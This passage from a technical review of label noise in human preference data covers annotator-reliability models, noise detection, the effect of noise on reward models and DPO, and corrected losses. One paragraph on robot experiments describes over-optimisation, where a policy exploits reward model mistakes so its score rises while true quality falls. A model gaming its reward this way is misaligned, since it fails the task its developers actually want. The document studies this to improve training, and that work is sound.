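| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Ines | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| Omar | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Ruth | 30 | 95% | 96% |

The estimates settle at accuracies of 90% for Ines, 80% for Omar and 60% for Ruth. At these values, Ines's label prevails when the other two both disagree with her, because Ruth's vote carries so little weight. This procedure is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". It needs at least three annotators here, because the agreement rate between two people gives only one equation for two unknown error rates. With three people, there are three pairwise agreement rates, which give three equations for the three unknowns.

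The full Dawid–Skene model replaces the single accuracy with a table for each annotator, which gives the probability of each label they could report given each possible true label. This lets the model represent an annotator who calls ties too often or tends to favour the first response.

The method depends on annotators making their mistakes independently. If Omar and Ruth both favour long answers, they will agree often, and the algorithm will treat their shared preference as correct and lower its estimate of Ines's accuracy when she disagrees. The data would also fit equally well if every correct answer were reversed, along with all three accuracies (to 10%, 20% and 40%). Only the assumption that most annotators are right more often than not rules that out. The basic model also doesn't account for how hard each pair is, so it will underestimate the accuracy of an annotator who happens to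 receive many close calls.

### Linking annotators through the rewards

Crowd-BT deals with close calls by combining annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each item a score s and each annotator k a quality η_k, the probability of reporting the true preference. The chance that annotator k chooses A over B is

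η_k · σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) · σ(s_B − s_A).

This is the flip model from earlier, with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_k, for each person. When η_k is 1, the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry. Someone who clicks at random has an η_k of 0.5, and their votes have no effect on the scores. Someone who has misread the instructions and picks the worse item has an η_k near 0, and the model reverses their votes.

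The algorithm starts by setting every η to 1 and estimating the scores as usual. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the η for each annotator that makes their votes most probable. Votes on pairs with a wide gap in scores mostly determine this value, because an annotator's success rate on such pairs is close to η. Votes on near-ties have little effect, since the model assigns every annotator about a 50% chance of success on them. The algorithm then refits the scores using the new η values and repeats the process.

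In the example of Ines, Omar and Ruth, η is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. If the current scores put A ahead of B by 2, a vote for B in ordinary Bradley–Terry training pushes that difference down with a loss gradient of size 0.88. In Crowd-BT, the size is 0.43 if the vote comes from Ines, 0.23 if it comes from Omar and 0.05 if it comes from Ruth. The three need not have judged the same pairs, as long as the scores connect the pairs they did judge. For language models, a response often appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to provide that connection.

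Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgements by 624 people about which of two passages was harder to read. It put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores annotator quality. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave only 66.9%. The gain from Crowd-BT was small, but most of the annotators were good, and nobody contributed more than 40 judgements, which left little evidence about each person.

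Accounting for annotator reliability matters more when annotators are worse. In simulations where average quality was 0.67, Crowd-BT raised the share of pairs in the right order from 80% to 87%. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds rater quality into a Bayesian version of this approach, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline.

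### Reliability estimates in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene estimation to language model training. Their method, RGPO, treats each annotation as a vote for one response, the other, or a tie, and estimates a three-by-three table for each annotator. It then takes the most probable answer for each pair and drops the pairs where that answer is a tie.

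RGPO also gives each remaining pair a weight in the DPO loss, based on how much reliable annotators agree. With the setting the researchers report in their comparison of formulas, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5, so the most disputed pairs still have more than half the influence of unanimous ones.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model on two automatic benchmarks, from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard. Across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three measures, 32 of the 36 results improved, 15 of them significantly, and four got slightly worse. Re-estimating the labels seems to matter more than the weights. Without the weights, the Llama model still reached 37.5% and 45.4%. With the weights but without the reliability estimates, it reached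 35.8% and 42.5%, about the same as plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and lower on Arena-Hard.

Part of RGPO's benefit may come from removing close calls. Under RGPO, 29% of MultiPref pairs were ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. In HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues checked this by dropping the MultiPref pairs about which annotators felt least confident. That filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of its length-adjusted gain on AlpacaEval 2, so filtering explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

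The reliability scores are less trustworthy. The lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of scores as one annotator. An "annotator" in that dataset may therefore be many people, and better benchmark results can't show that the estimated reliability describes any one person.

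A more basic problem is that RGPO assumes one true preference for each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues identify the same assumption in RLHF generally, where combining the votes of people who disagree is supposed to recover a true signal. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force one objectively correct answer and that the latent preference is only a statistical summary, but the arithmetic still treats departures from it as errors. If most annotators like detailed answers and a minority consistently prefers short ones, the minority will get low reliability scores. Its votes will then get less weight on every other question, including factual ones where its members may be right.

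### Flags from a trained model

When each example has only one label, a trained model can supply a second one for comparison. The open-source library Cleanlab does this with a method called confident learning. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so no classifier predicts labels it was trained on. For each possible label, it then averages the predicted probability of that label over the examples that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. If examples labelled "good" have an average predicted probability of 0.7 for "good", an example labelled "bad" with a predicted probability of 0.8 for "good" is likely mislabelled.

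In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets, including Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) and SHP, which is built from votes on Reddit comments.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
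| UltraFeedback | Models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues read these shares as estimated noise rates, but a flag only means that the label and the classifier disagree, and the classifier may be wrong. A classifier that had learned nothing would flag about half the examples in a balanced two-label dataset. SHP's 48% is close to that figure, so it could mean either that nearly half the labels are wrong or that the classifier could barely predict them.

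One reason to suspect the second explanation for HH-RLHF and SHP is that the paper's reward models score one response at a time, while both datasets record which of two responses won. A poor response can beat a worse one, so a classifier that never sees the other response will often disagree with the label. The 39% for HH-RLHF is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed, but the 37% isn't an error rate either.

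Even a perfect classifier would flag some labels that were not flipped. If every pair differed in reward by 1, annotators following Bradley–Terry would choose the worse response 27% of the time, and Cleanlab would flag all of those labels. A low flagged share can also understate the errors, because the classifier learns any bias that annotators have in common. So the 3.58% for HelpSteer shows that its labels are predictable, but not that they are right. Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the low shares to justify treating three of the datasets as nearly clean, and use the flagged share to decide how much data their training method should ignore.

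### How long the annotator took

An annotation tool can easily record how long each choice took. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers usually keep the timestamps even when they aren't interested in timing.

The main theory linking choices to the time they take is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, the annotator gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, each representing a response. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed set by the reward difference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a simple version that reduces exactly to the Bradley–Terry model when the times are discarded.

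Decision times are most useful when one response is so much better that people almost always choose it. As the Bradley–Terry difference grows from 3 to 5, the rate of choosing the better response rises only from 95% to 99%, a change that takes many labels to detect. In this version of the model, the average decision time falls by about a third over the same range. Dividing the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) by the average time gives the drift speed, and hence the reward difference.

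Response times can also show whether a 60–40 vote comes from people who firmly disagree or from a slight preference that everyone shares. People should decide quickly when their preference is firm, whichever side they take, and slowly when it is slight. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this difference to estimate the average strength of preference among people who disagree, without knowing who gave which label.

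But response times don't remove the one-label limit. When the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, the time depends on the size of the reward difference, not on which response the annotator chooses. A developer who already knew the difference would therefore learn nothing from the time about whether the label was flipped. Response times help by improving the estimate of the difference, which shows whether a contradictory label is surprising.

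The psychological evidence for the model is strong, and *ResponseRank* cites findings that response times often track reward differences learned from choices alone. But comparing two long chatbot answers is messier than the tasks psychologists usually time. Annotators spend much of the time reading, so a developer has to separate decision time from reading time. An annotator who clicks without reading also answers very quickly, and those answers would count as strong preferences under the simple model.

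### A few trusted labels, and the trouble with validation

A small set of pairs with trustworthy answers can settle questions that thousands of ordinary labels can't. Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd whose average quality was only 0.33, so most annotators tended to reverse the right answer. When Crowd-BT started by assuming that everyone was reliable, it put just 11% of pairs in the right order. When the researchers instead set each annotator's starting quality from five pairs with known answers, it got 90% right. Five answers measure an annotator's quality only very roughly, but they were enough to keep the algorithm from getting the ranking backwards.

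If 40 of 200 labels contradict the trusted answers, the mismatch rate is 20%, give or take about 6 points. As with agreement between annotators, this rate equals the flip rate only if the pairs are obvious. But if annotators make more mistakes on difficult text, a set of obvious pairs will make the data look cleaner than it is. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without experts could trust pairs on which at least 90% of more than ten annotators agree, but this would not remove errors that nearly all annotators share.

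Many developers would instead tune the flip rate. They would train a model at each of several assumed rates, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and keep the one that does best on comparisons held out from training. This works if the held-out labels are clean, as they were in Luo and colleagues' simulations. But held-out labels from the same annotators are as noisy as the training labels, and choosing the model with the lowest usual loss on them then selects the wrong one.

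Suppose annotators truly prefer A 99% of the time, and 20% of labels are flipped. The recorded labels then favor A 79.4% of the time. A model that corrects for the noise predicts 99%, while one that fits the recorded labels predicts 79.4%.

| Average loss on | Model predicting 99% | Model predicting 79.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Labels with 20% flips | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Computing the loss on noisy labels penalises the corrected model for its confidence, so tuning on them tends to select too little correction or none. The developer could add the assumed flips to the corrected model's predictions before computing the loss, so that it predicts the recorded labels, as the uncorrected model does. This makes the comparison fair if the flips are random, but it can't easily distinguish flips from close calls.

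When labels are flipped at random, accuracy is a safer measure than the loss because it keeps models in the same order on average. But 20% flips shrink a 5-point advantage on clean labels to 3 points, so the developer needs nearly three times as much validation data to detect it. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident a model is, so the developer can't use it to choose between two flip rates that lead to the same rankings. It also fails when annotators share a bias, because the model that has learned the bias will score best on their held-out labels.

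## What does noise do to training if nothing is done about it?

Random label flips make a model less confident, but they don't change which response it ranks higher as long as it has enough data and doesn't memorise individual labels. Real training can violate both conditions. Errors that depend on the content of the responses are worse, because they can reverse the ranking even with unlimited data.

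### Smaller margins in the same order

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20 in a Bradley–Terry model. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, A is recorded as the winner 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels learns a difference of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half the true one. The model still ranks A above B, because for a true preference rate p and a flip rate ε, the recorded rate ε + (1 − 2ε)p is above 50% whenever p is above 50% and ε is below 50%.

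Random label flips also preserve the Borda ranking that a model learns from many evenly covered pairs. If each label is flipped with probability ε < 1/2, an average win rate of b becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)b, so a response with a higher win rate still ranks higher.

Noise shrinks large margins proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, small margins shrink to about 60% of their true size, while a margin of 5 falls to 1.36. No fitted margin for a single pair can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the model can barely distinguish a much better response from a somewhat better one. A developer using reinforcement learning could compensate for uniform shrinkage by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but no single value of β can undo uneven shrinkage. The rDPO loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues prove tolerant of random flips, instead corrects the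 labels' effect on the loss.

### Why flipped pairs pull hardest

Ordinary DPO treats every comparison as correct, as Luo and colleagues point out. It weights each pair by σ(−d), which is largest when the policy strongly favours the response labelled worse. Suppose training has brought the policy to favour better responses by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has d = 2 and a weight proportional to σ(−2) = 0.12. A flipped pair has d = −2 and a weight proportional to σ(2) = 0.88, which is 7.4 times as large. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, they supply 65% of the total weight.

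If the network can't distinguish flipped pairs from correct ones, the two pulls balance at a margin of 1.39, the same ceiling as before. But a large network can also learn the wording of individual responses, and can then reduce the loss on a flipped pair by making its bad response more likely, with little effect on other pairs. Repeated passes through the data make this easier because the same wrong labels recur and still carry the largest weights. A network that can fit every pair separately will keep lowering the loss by widening all the recorded margins, including those for flipped pairs.

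The size of the gradient shows that training favours memorising flipped pairs, but not how quickly a language model memorises them. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks memorised wrong labels before they fitted the correct ones, and that the gap was larger when wrong labels were rarer. The evidence from preference data is weaker. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a training method that reduces the weight of pairs it treats as fragile. By the end of training, randomly flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average than clean ones, but most pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were clean.

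A reward model doesn't always memorise noisy labels, even after several passes over the data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HelpSteer2 for five passes. The labels ran from −3 (one response significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and they replaced varying shares of these with random grades. The more labels they randomised, the worse the model fitted its own training data. When every label was random, the fit barely improved.

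### Errors that depend on content

A flip rate above 50% on some kinds of pair reverses the majority preference on those pairs. Suppose that careful annotators would prefer a correct answer to a confident but false one 80% of the time, and that the confident tone causes 70% of labels on such pairs to flip. The correct answer then wins only 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 38% of the time, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this. If these pairs make up a tenth of the data and the rest have a flip rate of 5%, the overall flip rate is only 11.5%.

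Label noise can reverse the order of two responses' rewards even if no flip rate exceeds 50%. Suppose A's true reward is 3 above C's and B's is 1 above C's, but the dataset compares A and B only with C. A is a technical answer that annotators find hard to follow, so 40% of its labels flip, while B's labels are clean. A's fitted reward is then only 0.37 above C's, compared with 1 for B, so the model ranks B first and has effectively learned to penalise responses that are hard to judge.

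Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested content-dependent errors on simulated robots. A program compared clips of a robot's behaviour using the true reward, and the researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of its labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the robot's policy. The table gives the average final return (the total true reward in an episode) at a flip rate of 30%.

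| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips that resemble each other | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips that the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of about 80 to 230, so many of the gaps could be due to chance, but the fall from 473 to 182 is too large to dismiss as chance. In HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all three kinds of content-dependent error did more damage than random flips, while in Walker none did.

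These runs used RIME, an algorithm that tries to detect and correct wrong labels, so they don't show what happens when noise is left untreated. Li and colleagues also tried three algorithms without such a defence. RIME did not get the best result in 94% of the HalfCheetah cases, 63% of the Walker cases and 56% of the Quadruped cases. A defence designed for random flips can therefore fail to help when errors follow a pattern.

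Content-dependent errors can also do less harm than random ones. In CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole, a small vision-language model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong. The policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the model's errors involved similar images, so the reward model could still learn to penalise clearly bad positions. But when a larger vision-language model got 7% of comparisons wrong, the policy did worse than with random flips, with a return of −158 compared with −22 in a single run.

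### How much extra data noisy labels require

A larger dataset can compensate for random flips, but the number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the flip rate ε approaches 50%. If we count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, flips multiply the average by 1 − 2ε but don't reduce the scatter between individual labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so for close pairs, keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons.

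| Flip rate | Remaining signal (1 − 2ε) | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

The same factor appears in a theorem about policies trained directly on comparisons. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared or a hinge loss. They measure how often the trained policy gives a new pair a margin with the wrong sign. With N comparisons, the theorem allows any flip rate up to

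ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

and the error is then, with high probability, at most

c · exp( −dim · γ² / (5(2 + γ)) ),

where dim is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of a prompt, γ measures how tightly the representations cluster, and c is a constant. The error bound doesn't contain the flip rate, so a large, well-structured dataset can keep errors near zero until ε comes close to 50%. For loosely clustered data, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], ignoring logarithmic factors.

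The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Each prompt belongs to one of two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, and both clusters have the same two tokens as possible answers, with opposite preferences. The clusters must point in sufficiently different directions, flips must be random, and training must stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This last condition excludes the late stage when a network would memorise flipped pairs. Im and Li suggest that the theorem also covers flip rates that vary between examples, with ε as their average. That can't apply to the confident false answers above, where the order is reversed even though the flip rate averages 11.5%.

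Their experiments fit the theory's main prediction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two passes on statements about an AI's behaviour, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy held up longer for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the model represented in two well-separated groups, than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the groups were closer together. They again measured how well the model ranked held-out pairs, so the experiments don't show how noise would affect the text the model writes.

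### Injecting noise into language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how preference noise affects generated text. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summarisation and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true preference, and the researchers corrupted its labels before training. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained policy's response to the original policy's.

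Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, but completely random labels made the policy worse than before training. The shrinking signal in the labels explains much of this pattern. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

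Gao and colleagues also tested two other kinds of noise, sampling labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities and adding Gaussian noise to the rewards. At the same overall noise rate, both did about as much harm as random flips. But under all three kinds of noise, the better response was still more likely to win each comparison, so the experiments didn't test errors that make the worse response more likely to win. Their noise rate also counts close calls as errors. If labelers chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities on the reward model's own scale, a little over 20% of the summary labels and just under 30% of the dialogue labels would count as noisy even if nobody made a mistake.

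Standard ways of restraining training didn't solve the problem. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the reference model generally didn't help, and increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made results worse. Dropout usually makes individual examples harder to memorise, so this result doesn't suggest that memorisation was the main cause of the damage.

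Experiments on reward models appear more reassuring, partly because of how the results are reported. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and flipped 30% of the labels, on top of any errors already there. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, and about a quarter of the model's original lead over guessing.

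Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose, as expected from margin shrinkage. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips happened to reduce this.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested much heavier corruption, but a random grade often still favours the right response. If half the grades are random, about 21% of preferences reverse and 7% become ties, which leaves as much signal as a 25% flip rate does in a dataset without ties. The team evaluated its reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of response pairs where the better response is known and guessing scores about 0.5.

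| Grades randomised | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The overall decline is clear, but individual scores also vary for other reasons. For example, the RewardBench reasoning score rose from 0.619 to 0.724 when the share of random grades rose from 50% to 75%. When the researchers instead moved every grade one step up or down, the RewardBench average stayed at 0.846. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it, so it mainly tests errors in preference strength.

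### Tolerant reward models and fragile policies

Much of the apparent difference between reward models and policies comes from testing them at different flip rates. The policies Gao and colleagues trained also lost little performance at flip rates below 30%, and the reward model trained on half-random grades falls within that range. Both types of model fail as labels approach chance.

Accuracy also understates the damage that matters for a policy, because noise changes accuracy little on obvious pairs. Suppose a reward model's estimates of reward differences have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 20% flip rate then lowers the chance of ranking a pair correctly from nearly 100% to 98% if the true difference is 2.2, but from 84% to 72% if it is 0.5. A policy that already writes decent responses has to learn mostly from such close pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues found a similar pattern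 when they randomised half the grades. Accuracy fell from 0.941 to 0.894 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, but from 0.728 to 0.636 on its hard ones.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested what happens when a reward model trained on noisy labels selects responses. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, the researchers sampled its choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on these labels, then used the trained models to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt.

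The highest true reward achieved grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with or without noise. For the smaller model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. If reward follows this formula, cutting the dataset from 300,000 comparisons to 50,000 would lose only about a quarter of the reward gained between 600 and 300,000. Noise that acts mainly like a loss of data may therefore do little harm to a large dataset. But the fit doesn't measure how much noise reduces reward at each dataset size. The test was also relatively mild, because Bradley–Terry sampling mostly changes labels on pairs with similar true rewards, and each model saw the data only once.

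In the robot experiments, the policy was much more sensitive to noise. Raising the rate of random flips from 10% to 20% lowered the Walker's average return from 848 to 633. One likely reason is that training keeps pushing the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so the policy can exploit mistakes that rarely appear in a fixed set of test pairs. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. The policy's behaviour also supplies the clips for later comparisons, so an early mistake can affect which behaviour the reward model is trained on next.

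## Can the loss be corrected if the flip rate is known?

Random label flips shrink the margins a model learns. A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss to correct for this, so that with enough data the model learns the same margins it would have learned from clean labels. Label smoothing, one of the best-known corrections, doesn't achieve this, and the corrections that do can make the margins much too large when the assumed rate is too high.

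### The exact likelihood

Under the flip model, the dataset shows y_w as the better response with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d), where σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the annotator preferred it. The most direct correction is to maximise this probability, which means minimising

mixture loss = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)].

The margin d can come from a reward model or from a policy, so the same formula serves both.

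In the earlier example, annotators prefer A 90% of the time, but a 20% flip rate cuts A's recorded share to 74%. Ordinary training settles at a margin of 1.05. The mixture loss is lowest when ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d) equals 0.74. With ε = 0.2, this gives σ(d) = 0.9 and the true margin of 2.20.

Statisticians used this likelihood long before language models existed. Luo and colleagues use a 1988 version for misclassified data as a baseline and point out that Crowd-BT has the same form. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent loss by working out how flips distort the best-fitting model and then inverting the distortion. Their loss is −log[(e^d + a)/(e^d + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε). It differs from the mixture loss only by a constant, so training with either produces the same steps. They call it URM for reward models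 and UDPO for policies.

### Label smoothing

Write ℓ(d) for the ordinary loss, −log σ(d). Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Applied to the mixture, it gives

mixture loss ≤ (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d).

The right-hand side is cDPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in a 2023 note. It uses label smoothing, setting the target probability that the recorded winner is the better response to 1 − ε instead of 1.

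An upper bound on a loss can have its minimum in a different place from the loss itself. If A wins 74% of the recorded labels and ε is 0.2, cDPO trains the model towards a probability of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64.4% for A, which is a margin of 0.59. The true margin is 2.20, and uncorrected training gets closer to it, with 1.05. In effect, smoothing applies a second round of flips to labels that are already noisy. The model still ranks A first, and smoothing can make a network less likely to become very confident about individual labels, but it doesn't reverse the effect of the noise.

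### An unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed label's loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Their central result is that flips leave the expected value of this loss equal to the ordinary loss on the clean label. Suppose the clean label has margin d. The record shows it with probability 1 − ε and shows the reverse, with margin −d, with probability ε. The expected loss is therefore

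{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−d) − εℓ(d)]} / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(d) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(d).

The terms in ℓ(−d) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. For example, with d = 2 and ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.54 if the label is not flipped and 2.79 if it is. Weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, these losses average 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on the clean label.

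The individual values are widely scattered around their average. The variance derived by Chowdhury and colleagues gives a standard deviation of |d|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.33 in this example and 4.9 if the flip rate is 40%. Averaging over more comparisons reduces the effect of this scatter.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the mixture loss and cDPO for being biased, meaning that their expected values under noise differ from the clean loss. Despite this bias, the mixture loss has its minimum in the right place, as the 2.20 above shows, whereas cDPO does not.

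The names cDPO and rDPO are easy to confuse because the formulas differ only in a sign and in rDPO's division by 1 − 2ε. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the cDPO formula, with the plus sign and no division, as the definition of rDPO. Anyone comparing published results has to check which formula each experiment used.

### How hard each label pulls

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

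cDPO loss = ℓ(d) + εd
rDPO loss = ℓ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε).

So cDPO adds a constant downward push on every margin to ordinary DPO, and rDPO adds a constant upward push. Chowdhury and colleagues state the same result in terms of gradient weights, which set how strongly each label moves the model. The weight is σ(−d) for DPO, σ(−d) − ε for cDPO and σ(−d) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. Differentiating the mixture loss gives a weight of (1 − 2ε)σ(d)σ(−d) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)]. The table shows all four weights at ε = 0.2, without the factor β that they share when training a policy.

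| Margin of the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 (model strongly agrees) | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The weight in cDPO reaches zero at a margin of d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, and is negative beyond it, so training reduces larger margins. Even a model that memorises every label will stop at 1.39. This limits how confidently the model can learn a flipped label, but it won't prevent the model from learning one, because a label that the model strongly contradicts still has a weight of 0.78.

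The mixture loss gives almost no weight to labels at a margin of −4, because a label that contradicts a confident model is probably flipped. At this flip rate, if the model's margins were right, 93% of labels at that margin would be flipped. Wang and colleagues show that the weight peaks at d = ½ log a, which is −0.69 here, so training concentrates on pairs the model scores similarly. A model that is confident in the wrong answer therefore learns very slowly from the labels that could correct it.

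rDPO gives contradicted labels more weight than ordinary DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the extra weight moves the model faster in the right direction when a label is correct and faster in the wrong direction when it is flipped, but helps overall because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. At the start of training, when d is 0, the 80% of labels that are correct push one way with a weight of 0.83, and the 20% that are flipped push the other way with the same weight. The net push is 0.50, the same as clean labels would give in ordinary DPO. Noisy labels give a net push of 0.30 in ordinary DPO and 0.18 in cDPO.

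rDPO and the mixture loss are also similar in a way the table doesn't show. Suppose the model favours A over B by 4. In both losses, a label for B then has 3.7 times the weight of a label for A, compared with 55 times in ordinary DPO. The two losses have equal ratios at every margin and flip rate, so they lead to the same margin when a pair has many labels. But the mixture loss gives almost no total weight to pairs on which the model is already confident, while rDPO keeps training the model on them.

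But the weight in rDPO never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here. If a network can fit every recorded label, including the flipped ones, it can reduce the rDPO loss without limit by making all the margins larger. The same thing can happen without memorisation. Suppose 85 of 100 labels on a pair favour A and the assumed flip rate is 20%. Even if annotators always preferred A, its expected share of the labels would be only 80%, so the correction implies that they prefer A (0.85 − 0.2)/0.6 = 108% of the time. No margin can produce a probability above 100%, so the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The mixture loss for this pair also falls as the margin grows, but it levels off and its gradient approaches zero.

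### A finite target without a flip rate

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, limits margins without estimating any noise. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives its loss as

IPO loss = (d − ½)².

The loss is lowest at a margin of ½, so training pulls back any margin that exceeds it. In ordinary DPO, a pair whose recorded labels all agree has no finite best margin. The survey says that IPO's creators wanted to avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry model, and it describes their small synthetic experiment, in which DPO could overfit and IPO avoided the problem.

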